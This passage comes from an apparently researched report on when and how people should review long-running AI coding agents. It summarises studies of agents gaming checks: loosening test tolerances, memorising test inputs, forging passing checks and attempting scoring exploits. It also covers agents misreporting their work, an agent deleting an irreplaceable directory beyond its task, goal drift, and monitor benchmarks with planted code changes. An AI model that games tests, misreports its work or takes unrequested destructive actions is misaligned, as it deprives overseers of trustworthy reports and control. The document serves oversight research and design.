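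With 12 people, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a loss of about half a standard deviation to a gain of nearly one. The second and third studies also used finished runs, so they are only indirect evidence about check-ins. Reviewing work in progress could be easier, because there is less of it, or harder, because there is no final answer to test. Suh and colleagues tested a different display with 14 researchers, who felt they understood the agent's decisions better and found the work less demanding. Given the checklist result, feeling that they understood more does not establish that people would catch more errors.

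Outside the laboratory, people may not watch their agents at all. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched their agents work, and those who opened a log or a reasoning trace mostly skimmed it. They usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and the researchers think this is the main reason they saw little need to watch. Developers have more reason to watch longer runs, but they also have more to read.

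Many of the developers used shortcuts when they reviewed the finished work. Some judged the result by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Several relied on passing tests, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. Another developer still read and approved every line. On the sales job, both shortcuts would miss a step the agent added to the plan or a comparison test it loosened. The interviews rely on developers' memories of working with 2025 agents, so they can't establish how many errors these habits let through.

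### Using a model to find the decisions that need a person

If people rarely watch and miss many errors when they do look, a second model could read the trace and show them only the decisions that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well models can do this. The benchmark contains three sets of 100 software engineering examples, and the paper reports results for eight models.

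SilentSwap is the set closest to goal substitution. Each example has a detailed task document and a project in which five pieces of code have been changed so that they no longer do what the document specifies but still pass the project's existing tests. For instance, a program that should count only exact matches might now accept similar answers. The monitoring model has to find and explain each change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the eight models scored between 0.13 and 0.69 for explaining the changes and between 0.17 and 0.51 for locating them.

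Another set, FeedbackTrace, uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat, the collection used in the studies of plan divergence. Sun and colleagues cut each session off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor reads everything up to that point and has to identify the decision. Its answers scored 0.26 to 0.51 for matching the user's actual concern, depending on the model. It cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions.

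Longer records made this harder. Averaged over three of the models, the share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest third. This is a problem for check-ins because reviewers need the most help with long runs.

The researchers also tested a program that uses fixed rules to organise the record before the monitor reads it. The program groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, and keeps links to the original text. All eight monitors got better at citing correct evidence with the program, doing so in 37% to 61% of sessions. Their scores for identifying the decision improved less, reaching 0.28 to 0.52, and one model did slightly worse. The monitors apparently found it easier to locate the right passage in a trace than to understand why a person would object to it.

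FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that a user noticed and disliked, so it can't include substitutions that the user missed. SilentSwap fills some of that gap with artificial changes. Two other language models graded the explanations in both sets. The scores measure only the monitors' performance, not whether a person who received their findings would make better decisions.

In a smaller trial, Sun and colleagues connected the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tested it on five research tasks adapted from documented failures. The harness started a review when a request left an important choice open, when the agent changed its approach, or when it was about to draw a conclusion. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the reviews and in none without them. In one task, a check of an outside service had passed by reusing a saved response, so nobody knew whether the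 live service worked. Because the five cases were chosen for their known faults, they can show that the method works, but not how often it would work or how many false alarms it would raise.

### What agents gain by asking

An agent can avoid a substitution by asking before it guesses, but first it has to notice that something is missing. AgentMonBench's third set, SpecGAP, tests a version of this skill. Sun and colleagues deleted 484 conditions from 100 task documents and left the finished code unchanged. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened document doesn't specify, and write a question about it. In one example, the missing condition is how to score unanswered questions, a choice that could reverse a ranking.

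Without the organised record, the models scored 0.12 to 0.49 for finding the missing conditions and 0.31 to 0.93 for the quality of their questions. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but finding the missing conditions seems to be harder than wording the questions. The monitor also has an advantage over an agent at work, because it can see earlier decisions in the finished code. The agent on the sales job would have to realise unprompted that it's unclear whether "the same figures" allows for rounding.

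Two other papers from 2026, *Ambig-SWE* and *Ask or Assume*, study coding agents that look for such gaps and ask about them during the task. *Ambig-SWE* uses a simulated user to provide the feedback. Simulated users let researchers run many tests cheaply, but they can reply at once and never tire of questions, so experiments with them are likely to overstate what an agent would gain from asking a busy engineer.

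Evidence with real people is favourable but more mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three systems, including Magentic-UI, in which agents did better with a person involved than on their own. They also cite *Collaborative Gym* (Shao and colleagues, 2024), where collaboration improved results with both simulated and real users, although communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users. A wider review of 106 experiments found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

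The aquarium task shows that an agent can raise the right question and still fail to act on the answer. Ticket prices depended on whether the visitor lived in Washington State, and the agent assumed that the user didn't. Only two of the 12 participants noticed this assumption, one because they happened to be watching at the time and the other because the agent raised it. Both asked for the residents' price, but the agent failed to provide it to either.

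Participants in that study liked the agent's questions and wanted more of them, though some preferred to get them all in one interruption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every decision would be too much, and suggest making users aware of smaller assumptions in some other way. On the sales job, the agent should stop and ask before it estimates a single total, because that would break a condition of the request. It can choose which week's data to use for timing the queries and list that choice in the next check-in.

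## Which goal substitutions each checkpoint can catch

A reviewer can catch a substituted goal only if the checkpoint comes after the substitution and includes evidence of it. For example, a deployment request that shows only a passing test won't reveal that the agent loosened the test.

The agent can substitute a different goal when it reads the request, chooses how to prove success, meets an obstacle, loses track of the request over hours of work, or reports the result.

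### The agent misreads the request

Suppose the agent takes "the figures" to mean the regional totals at the top of the sales report. It decides it may estimate the shop totals, and when those fail the comparison test, it narrows the test to the regional totals.

If the plan includes the line "keep the regional totals the same", the engineer can correct it in a minute. But if the plan repeats "same figures" from the request, the engineer and the agent will interpret the phrase differently. To expose the difference, the engineer could ask the agent to name some figures that must match, such as last Tuesday's total for one small shop. At a gate on edits to the test, the engineer would see the agent narrowing it, and a check-in that compared old and new shop totals would show the effect. If the only gate were on deployment, the engineer would just see a passing test.

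Misreadings are common in practice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support. That left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode could belong to more than one category:

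| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% |

In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left something important out of the request. One developer asked for pagination and wanted separate numbered pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. If the agent had stated that choice in a plan, the developer could have corrected it.

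The categories describe what went wrong but not when it began, and they include honest mistakes. 5,785 of the sessions come from SWE-chat, so they overlap with the evidence on plan divergence and self-reports.

### The plan adopts an easier test

The engineer can most easily catch the comparison test's tolerance being raised from a penny to 2% when reviewing the plan, if the plan includes the number. Wording such as "Update the comparison test" would hide the change. If edits to the test file require approval, the engineer would see the number later, unless the harness automatically allows edits covered by the approved plan. At a check-in, the engineer should compare the test with the original request rather than the approved plan.

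An agent can also adopt an easier standard without touching the test, by treating the test as the whole goal. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied this with 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The researchers kept back further tests that combined the same features, as a real user would, and calculated a gap:

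> gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

An agent that passes all the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 45 percentage points. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, which was run with several different models, nearly always passed almost all the visible tests. But Claude Code's average gap was about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and giving agents more attempts didn't reliably reduce the gap.

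Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score without doing what the score should measure. That label is too strong for some cases, because an agent that honestly builds each feature but fails to make them work together will also have a gap. It clearly fits others, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

On the sales job, an agent could do something similar by storing last week's totals and returning them whenever the test runs the job for last week. The test would pass without any edit to the test file. The engineer could catch this by running the new job on a week of data the agent hasn't seen.

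### An obstacle appears during the work

The agent can follow a sound plan for two hours before its attempt at an exact rewrite of the query stalls and it switches to sampling. Plan approval happens too early to catch that switch, and editing the query doesn't require approval. A check-in triggered by the sudden drop in running time would show the engineer the new query and the changed shop totals. Without that check-in, the engineer's last chance to catch the switch is the deployment request, which needs to include a fresh comparison of the figures.

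An obstacle can also lead an agent to cause damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Requiring human approval before deletion would have helped, as long as the request showed what the directory contained.

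*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on coding tasks that take them several hours. In 15 of 20 audited tasks, at least one run included an attempt to cheat the scoring, and in 10, at least one attempt went far enough to count as an exploit. None of the exploits earned a reward. These figures count tasks, so they don't show what share of runs involved cheating.

Several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more, so a reviewer might have had time to notice them. They also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as honest runs on the same task. A harness could start a check-in when an agent finishes a hard part of the work using unusually few tokens. Some honest solutions will trigger a check-in too, but the engineer needs only a few minutes to look at the change.

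### The goal fades during a long run

Suppose the agent switches off the slow northern region, and the part of the comparison test that covers it, to make each trial faster. The engineer approves this as a temporary change. Two hours later the job is fast, but the agent never switches the region back on.

Plan approval would help only if the agent had foreseen the temporary change and listed a step to reverse it. A gate on an action can't catch the agent's failure to take it. A check-in or a deployment request could reveal the omission if it listed the regions in the old and new reports side by side.

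In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of failure in a simulated investment fund. They gave agents a main goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. In one setting, emails and news stories pushed the agents towards profit. In another, they instructed the agents to pursue profit for a while and then return to the main goal.

The drift score was the drop in the share of available money that an agent invested in line with its main goal, compared with a run without these influences. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. A separate measure of drift through inaction was based on holdings that the agent should have sold but kept.

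The four models came from the Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o families. When returning to the main goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases across 240 runs, including some with 64 steps on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The models consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. They mostly drifted much less when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, so length alone didn't seem to be the cause. Arike and colleagues think agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier actions, though they consider the evidence for this only suggestive.

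In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and with GPT-4o mini for comparison. All except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the longest version of the task with a temporary goal, the newer models again took over from GPT-4o mini, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old holdings. Menon and colleagues ran each stock-trading test only ten times, and results from a simulated emergency room suggest that the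 effect depends heavily on the setting.

Asking the agent what its goal is can catch some drift, but not all of it. In the experiments by Arike and colleagues, models that drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal. But several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested could state the right goal and still failed to act on it. The engineer should therefore look at the regions in the report even if the agent restates the request correctly.

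Correcting the agent in the same conversation may not be enough either, because its earlier work is still there for it to imitate. Starting a new session from the original request and the last good version of the files may be safer, though neither experiment tested this. Reminders of the goal can also help. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in long conversations levelled off and that such reminders reduced it.

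Lost context seems to cause few of the problems developers notice. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of their episodes to it, including one kind in which an agent deleted something the developer had asked it to keep. But they couldn't determine a cause in 27% of episodes, and the model's cause labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

### The final claim exceeds the work

An agent may compare only three shops' totals and then report that every shop matches. Plan approval and any check-ins before the final report come too early to catch this, but the engineer can use the plan to specify what evidence the report must include. A deployment gate can catch the false claim if the harness runs the full comparison itself and attaches the result.

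In Tang and colleagues' data, 28% of the episodes with inaccurate reports also involved a violated constraint. In those episodes, the agent reported that it had met a condition set by the developer despite visible evidence that it hadn't. The rate of problems per developer message fell over the study period, but inaccurate reports and violated constraints made up a growing share of the problems.

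Reviewing the end of a trace may not reveal a goal substitution. The final step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed coding and command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. They also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, mostly on open-ended, science-style tasks where no automatic check could expose them.

An independent check during the run can stop a false claim from becoming the basis for later work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task among three model roles. A manager assigns one small piece of work, an executor does it, and an auditor inspects the resulting files or screens. The auditor can't change them and doesn't see the executor's reasoning. The harness records a piece of work as complete only if the auditor has confirmed it.

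With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised success from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each executor also started with a fresh context and a smaller task, so the comparison can't isolate the auditor's contribution. The comparison also measured how many tasks succeeded, not how many false claims were caught. Few published documents describe independent checks. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 documents and found such checks clearly visible in only 4.

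### The five cases on the sales job

The table assumes that the engineer reads what each checkpoint shows and has placed gates on test edits and deployment.

| Where the goal changes | Plan approval | Approval gate | Check-in | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading the request:** the agent keeps only the regional totals exact | Shows it if the plan names which figures must match | Shows the narrowed test | Shows changed shop totals | A misreading behind the words "same figures" |
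| **Choosing the test:** tolerance rises from a penny to 2% | Shows it if the plan gives the number | Shows the edit to the test | Shows the new tolerance | Code written to fit the test without editing it |
| **Meeting an obstacle:** the agent adds sampling after an exact rewrite stalls | Shows nothing, because the obstacle is unknown | Shows it at deployment if the request includes fresh figures | Shows the sampled query and changed totals | A workaround added after the last comparison |
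| **Losing the goal:** a region stays switched off | Shows it only if the plan includes switching it back on | Shows it at deployment if the request lists the regions | Shows the missing region | Anything else the agent forgot to restore |
| **Reporting the result:** the agent checks three shops and claims all match | Can only specify the evidence required | Shows the gap if the harness runs the full comparison | Shows earlier false claims, but not the final one | Claims that no independent test covers |

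### When decisive errors occur

Two studies from 2026 located the point where failed runs went wrong. They cover all kinds of errors, so they are only indirect evidence about when agents substitute goals.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest decisive error in each of 486 failed runs. An error was decisive if correcting it and continuing correctly from there would have led to success. Of these runs, 400 were airline and retail customer service tasks, averaging 29 steps, and 86 were coding tasks, averaging 120. The agents used models such as GPT-5 for customer service and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for coding. Three people labelled each run, with suggestions from three models.

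The decisive error often came in the middle of the run or later, because the agents spent the early steps gathering information. Only about 15% of the errors in each group concerned planning, while 57% to 61% concerned reasoning about what the agent had learned. An agent can plan at any point in a run, so these labels don't show when the errors occurred. In the coding runs, 73% of decisive errors contradicted the task instructions. Substituted goals often do this, but honest mistakes can too. The researchers had also dropped 24 coding runs in which no two people agreed on the decisive step.

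Most errors aren't decisive. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted an average of 7.6 errors per run, and agents later repaired 62% of the non-decisive ones. A reviewer who stopped the agent at every error would often interrupt it over a problem it would have fixed itself.

Rahman and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting only decisions that were wrong on the evidence available and took the agent off any path to a solution. Human annotators marked the first such mistake in each of 2,518 runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks, 565 on coding tasks and 102 on biological data analysis. First mistakes appeared at many points, so no fixed review time would suit them all. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point.

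After a first mistake, the agent failed the task in 69.5% of runs. It noticed the mistake without an error message or other sign from the environment only about one time in seven. The paper is an unfinished draft that describes its recovery findings as directional. After a mistake, agents solved 72% of coding tasks but only 19% of command-line tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the failing tests and error messages that often expose mistakes in coding environments. An agent that adopts an easier test loses that help, because the test passes.

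### Why early review isn't enough

The engineer should put most of the effort into reviewing the plan when the problem is a misread request or a loosened test that appears there, because no work can go to waste at that stage.

The argument fails when the cause doesn't exist yet. Reading the plan more carefully can't reveal a decision that the agent makes only after the exact rewrite stalls. The evidence that decisive errors often come later suggests this isn't unusual. Reviewers also miss many of the faults already in a plan.

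The engineer can reduce the problem by adding a rule to the plan: "If an exact rewrite can't get below ten minutes, stop and tell me the best time you reached." This decides how the agent should respond before anyone knows what the obstacle will be. But the rule works only if the agent follows it two hours later. Tang and colleagues found that violated constraints were the most common problem in the sessions they studied, and they attributed 74% of those cases to an agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Low plan divergence wouldn't rule out such a failure, so the engineer still needs to check the figures later.

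### Why gates on dangerous actions aren't enough

Another view is that a substituted goal does little harm until the agent deletes, sends or deploys something, so the engineer can let the agent work freely and guard only those actions.

Such gates are worth having because Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, 75% of them irreversible and none of them necessary for the task. A simple search for suspicious patterns missed 77% of these actions, so a gate triggered only by a short list of commands would probably miss many too.

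But an agent can replace its goal using only harmless steps, such as loosening a tolerance or sampling the data. A checkpoint on edits to the test would catch the looser tolerance but miss code written to suit the test, such as the memorising compiler in Zhao and colleagues' study. An agent can build such code through ordinary changes to files it is allowed to edit.

The deployment gate protects the managers only if the engineer also sees the figures, and even then the agent has already spent four hours on the wrong job.

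In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes in Tang and colleagues' sessions, the problem wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust but didn't damage a system. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. These figures suggest that gates on destructive actions alone would miss most of the problems developers complain about. Such gates may still be necessary, since some developers may have prevented damage by refusing an action.

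### How often people catch a substituted goal

None of the main experiments with human reviewers measured how often they catch goal substitutions, so the detection rate is unknown for all three kinds of human checkpoint. Reviewers checked plans with faulty steps in the study by He and colleagues, dangerous commands in Anthropic's, and finished answers in the one by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The closest observation is the estimated ticket price in the aquarium task, but six cases are far too few to give a rate.

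Tang and colleagues' data include an episode only if the developer objected or made a correction. Most problems that an agent fixed before anybody complained would therefore be missing, as would those that nobody noticed. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91.5% ended after the developer objected and 3.0% after the agent corrected itself, but these figures can't establish how often agents fix their own problems.

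Tests of automated reviewers are the best available substitute for some purposes. The code changes that Sun and colleagues planted come closest to a substituted goal. The researchers confirmed each change with a new test that the original code passed and the altered code failed. The models' uneven scores give some idea of how hard such changes are to find, but they don't show how well an engineer who knows the sales report would do.

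Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best found the exact step in 26.8% of coding runs and 32.3% of command-line runs. Judging whether a coding run had failed at all was easier. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of them. An engineer who relied on these models to decide when to check a run would face many unnecessary interruptions with GPT-5.5 or many missed failures with Claude Opus 4.6.

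## Choosing where to stop and how much to review at once

Neither agents nor monitoring models reliably pick the right moment for a review, so the engineer has to decide when to review the work. A simple calculation balances the time each check takes against the further work the agent may build on an error before the next check.

### The best interval between checks

Suppose serious errors arise at random, at an average rate of λ per minute of the agent's work. A check takes c minutes and always finds an error if there is one. If the engineer checks every τ minutes, checking costs c/τ per minute of work. An error is equally likely at any point between two checks, so the agent builds on it for an average of τ/2 minutes before the engineer finds it. The total is

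> cost per minute of work = c/τ + λτ/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, −c/τ² + λ/2 = 0, which gives

> τ = √(2c/λ)

If a check on the sales job takes 3 minutes and the agent makes one serious error in 600 minutes of work (both numbers are invented), the best interval between checks is √(2 × 3 × 600) = 60 minutes. Over the four-hour run, checks would then take 12 minutes and errors would spoil another 12 minutes of work on average, for a total of 24. A single check at the end would raise the total to about 50 minutes, nearly all of it spoiled work. Checking every five minutes would raise it to 145, with nearly all of that time spent on the checks.

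The engineer doesn't need to find the exact best interval. Checking every 30 minutes or every two hours would take up 30 minutes over the run instead of 24. Because of the square root, overestimating the error rate by a factor of four would only halve the interval and add six minutes.

The formula weighs lost agent time and reviewer time equally. If a minute of the engineer's time is worth ten of the agent's, c rises from 3 to 30 and the best interval increases to about 190 minutes. If managers are waiting for the report, a lost agent minute is worth more and the best interval gets shorter.

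### When a check can miss the error

Let d be the detection probability. An error that the engineer misses survives for another whole interval, and the engineer needs an average of 1/d checks to find it. The agent therefore builds on the error for τ/2 minutes before the first check and (1/d − 1)τ minutes after it, or τ(1/d − 1/2) in all. The best interval becomes

> τ = √(c / (λ(1/d − 1/2)))

With the same 3-minute check and one error in 600 minutes, the results are:

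| Detection probability | Best interval | Average cost over four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 0.8 | 49 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 0.5 | 35 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.2 | 20 minutes | 72 minutes |

These are long-run averages. In a real run, an error can also survive the last check and end up in the finished report.

Improving a check is often better than doing it more frequently. A 6-minute check that catches 80% of errors, made every 69 minutes, loses the same total time as a 3-minute check that catches 50%, made every 35 minutes, but it interrupts the engineer half as often.

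The formula also assumes that every check is a fresh chance to find the error. If each check-in shows only a passing test, the engineer will miss a loosened tolerance every time. Frequent checks can also lower d, as they did for Anthropic's testers, who let more dangerous commands through as the prompts added up. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews get worse when approval requests are too frequent or rushed. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, objects to treating the reviewer as perfect and always available, and models attention as a limited supply that each request uses up. His results on fatigue come from that model, and he offers them as a reason to run a study with people.

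### The same problem in computing

Young derived √(2c/λ) in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) for a different kind of checkpoint, a saved copy of a running program that lets it restart after a failure. For an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save its work and ran for just under 15 hours between failures, the formula gave a save every 21 minutes.

Young assumed that operators notice a failure almost immediately. A crashed program loses the work it did between the last save and the crash, while an agent wastes the work it does between the error and the next check. Both losses average half an interval, so the formulas match.

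A substituted goal is closer to what computer scientists call a silent error, which corrupts a result without stopping the program. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit et al., 2024) covers errors that only a check can reveal. When a check finds one, the program returns to its last verified state and loses the whole interval. The second term of the formula therefore doubles to λτ, and the best interval falls to √(c/λ), where c now includes both checking and saving. With the sales-job numbers, the best interval is about 42 minutes.

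If the agent added the sampling in a separate change, the engineer can keep the work that came before it. If the agent mixed the sampling in with everything else it did in the past hour, the engineer has to go back to the last accepted version. The harness should therefore save a version of the files at every check.

### Choosing between the steps of a task

The interval formulas assume that work is uniform throughout a run, but an agent's steps differ in length and difficulty. *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem* (Toueg and Babaoğlu, 1983) shows how to choose the boundaries between a program's tasks at which to save a copy of its state. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, CHI 2026) uses a similar method to decide when a person should check an agent.

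#### How people deal with an agent's errors

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people supervise three commercial or public agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the others. Most of them followed the same pattern:

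1. **Confirm.** They compared the final screen with what they had expected.
2. **Diagnose.** If it looked wrong, they skimmed the history and then went through it from the beginning until they found the first wrong step.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated the work from there to the end.

People confirmed the result in all 40 trials, went on to diagnosis in 35 and made a correction in 33. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's log and its actions. In one case, the log recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th.

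Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Six thought that being able to take over at any time still left them unsure when to look. They also didn't want to check everything, and one would rather have done the task themselves than review each step.

#### The recursion

The method turns this pattern into an expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. T[i, j] is the expected time to get from there to a correct finish:

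> T[i, j] = time to confirm step j
>
> + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × best time from j
>
> + the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(m is the first wrong step) × (time to diagnose steps i+1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo m to j + best time from m − 1)

The "best time from j" is the smallest T[j, k] over all the places k where the next check could be. The probability that several steps are all correct is the product of their success probabilities. The probability that m is the first wrong step is the product of the success probabilities of the steps before it, multiplied by the probability that m fails. The time for doing each step once doesn't appear because it is the same for every schedule.

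T appears on both sides of the formula, so the solver works backwards from the last step. That step always gets a check, which leaves only one choice for the step before it. The solver calculates the time for that choice, uses it to compare the two choices one step earlier, and continues to the start. It can leave out the time for corrections, because the user has to correct every error no matter when the check happens. If the user finds an error and goes back a few steps, the solver has already calculated the best next check from there. If the agent changes its plan, the solver starts again with the remaining steps.

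#### Working the end of an example

Zhou and colleagues give a five-step example in which confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The last two steps each succeed with probability 0.85.

After step 4, the only possible check is at step 5. It costs 1 unit. With probability 0.15, step 5 is wrong, and the user spends 1 unit on diagnosis and 1 on redoing it, and is then back after step 4. If x is the expected time,

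> x = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + x), so x = 1.53

After step 3, the user can check next at step 5 or at step 4. Take step 5 first. Step 4 is wrong with probability 0.15, which costs 1 unit of diagnosis and 2 of redoing, and returns the user to step 3. Step 4 is right and step 5 wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. That costs 2 units of diagnosis and 1 of redoing, and returns the user to step 4. If y is the expected time,

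> y = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + y) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53), so y = 2.39

If the user checks at step 4 instead, the expected time is

> 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39) = 2.96

It is therefore better to skip the check at step 4. The check would waste one unit when both steps are correct, which happens 72% of the time. It would save one unit when step 4 is wrong, because the agent wouldn't have to redo step 5, but that happens only 15% of the time. When step 4 is right and step 5 is wrong, the check would take one unit and save one unit of diagnosis.

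The choice depends on how long the agent takes to redo its work. With the other numbers unchanged, the check at step 4 becomes worthwhile once redoing a step takes about five times as long as checking it. On the sales job, redoing a step could easily take half an hour and checking it three minutes, so the extra check would be worthwhile.

#### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people from a university, most of whom used language models weekly or daily. The agent was simulated, with fixed timing and planted errors taken from real agents' failures. Each participant did every kind of task twice with the error in the same place, once with the solver's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. A seventh trial had no error, so people wouldn't always expect one.

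| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Average task completion time fell by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. People spent more time confirming in total, although each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to look at. They spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work.

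Nearly all of the benefit came in tasks with early errors, where intermediate checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by only about 2% when the error came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because both trials in each pair contained an error. At the assumed success rates, about a third of runs would have no error, and in those runs the extra checks only take up time. The experiment also compared the schedule with only one alternative, so it can't show that people do better with the solver's choice of steps than with evenly spaced checks.

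Zhou and colleagues compared their solver's schedule of checks with random schedules, simulating 5,000 runs of each. Too few checks led to a lot of repeated work, and too many wasted time on confirmation. The best random schedules had about as many checks as the solver's and were only slightly slower. When all steps are alike, the number of checks evidently matters much more than their exact positions.

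The placement of checks matters more when some steps are riskier than others. In a 16-step example, the solver placed checks close together around four steps with a 75% chance of success and further apart elsewhere. The number of checks also depended heavily on overall reliability. Nearly every step got a check when the success rate per step was 70% or less, and only the last step got one at 99%.

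Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. When asked whether the checks disrupted their work, 77% disagreed. But people wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as shopping, where the agents often failed. An engineer's feeling that a task is routine is therefore a poor reason to leave it unchecked.

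### Where the assumptions fail

The tasks in the experiment took about four minutes each. Several of the method's assumptions are harder to defend for a four-hour run in which the agent may replace its goal.

**The recursion assumes that reviewers find every error present at a check.** It has no term for the probability of detection. Even in the small study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of those, all in Overcooked, they could see that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

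A missed error does extra damage here because the method treats everything before a successful check as correct. If the engineer accepts the sampled query after an hour without seeing its error, and notices strange shop totals two hours later, a search that starts from the last accepted version will miss the cause.

**Results are clearly right or wrong.** In the small study, one agent booked a hotel that cost slightly more than others but had better transport, and participants couldn't easily call that an error. Substituted goals are often ambiguous in the same way, so the engineer has to resolve the ambiguity in the plan.

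**Success rates are known.** Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with rates from benchmarks and updating them as the agent works. In the simplest version, the estimate is the share of successes so far, including some imaginary earlier results based on the benchmark. An agent that starts with nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure has a rate of 90%, and two real failures reduce it to 9/12, or 75%. But if the engineer misses an error, the harness counts it as a success and schedules fewer checks.

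Benchmark rates can also overstate how well agents do on long runs. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Milestone, a coding benchmark on which agents score about 80% or more when they start each milestone from a clean copy of the project, but at best 38% when they have to continue from their own earlier code. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since early failures also affect the second, but an engineer who measures steps in isolation could easily set the checks too far apart.

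A system's accuracy is not enough to determine how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems that differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

The interval formulas depend on the assumption that errors arrive at a steady rate, and the recursion depends on a related one, that an agent's chance of success at each step is fixed in advance. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found no general, tested theory of how their work deteriorates. The evidence it covers includes bursts of warning signs before a failure, and agents that either stay coherent or break down, with little in between. Similarly, Young wrote in 1974 that computer failures tended to cluster "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed ...".

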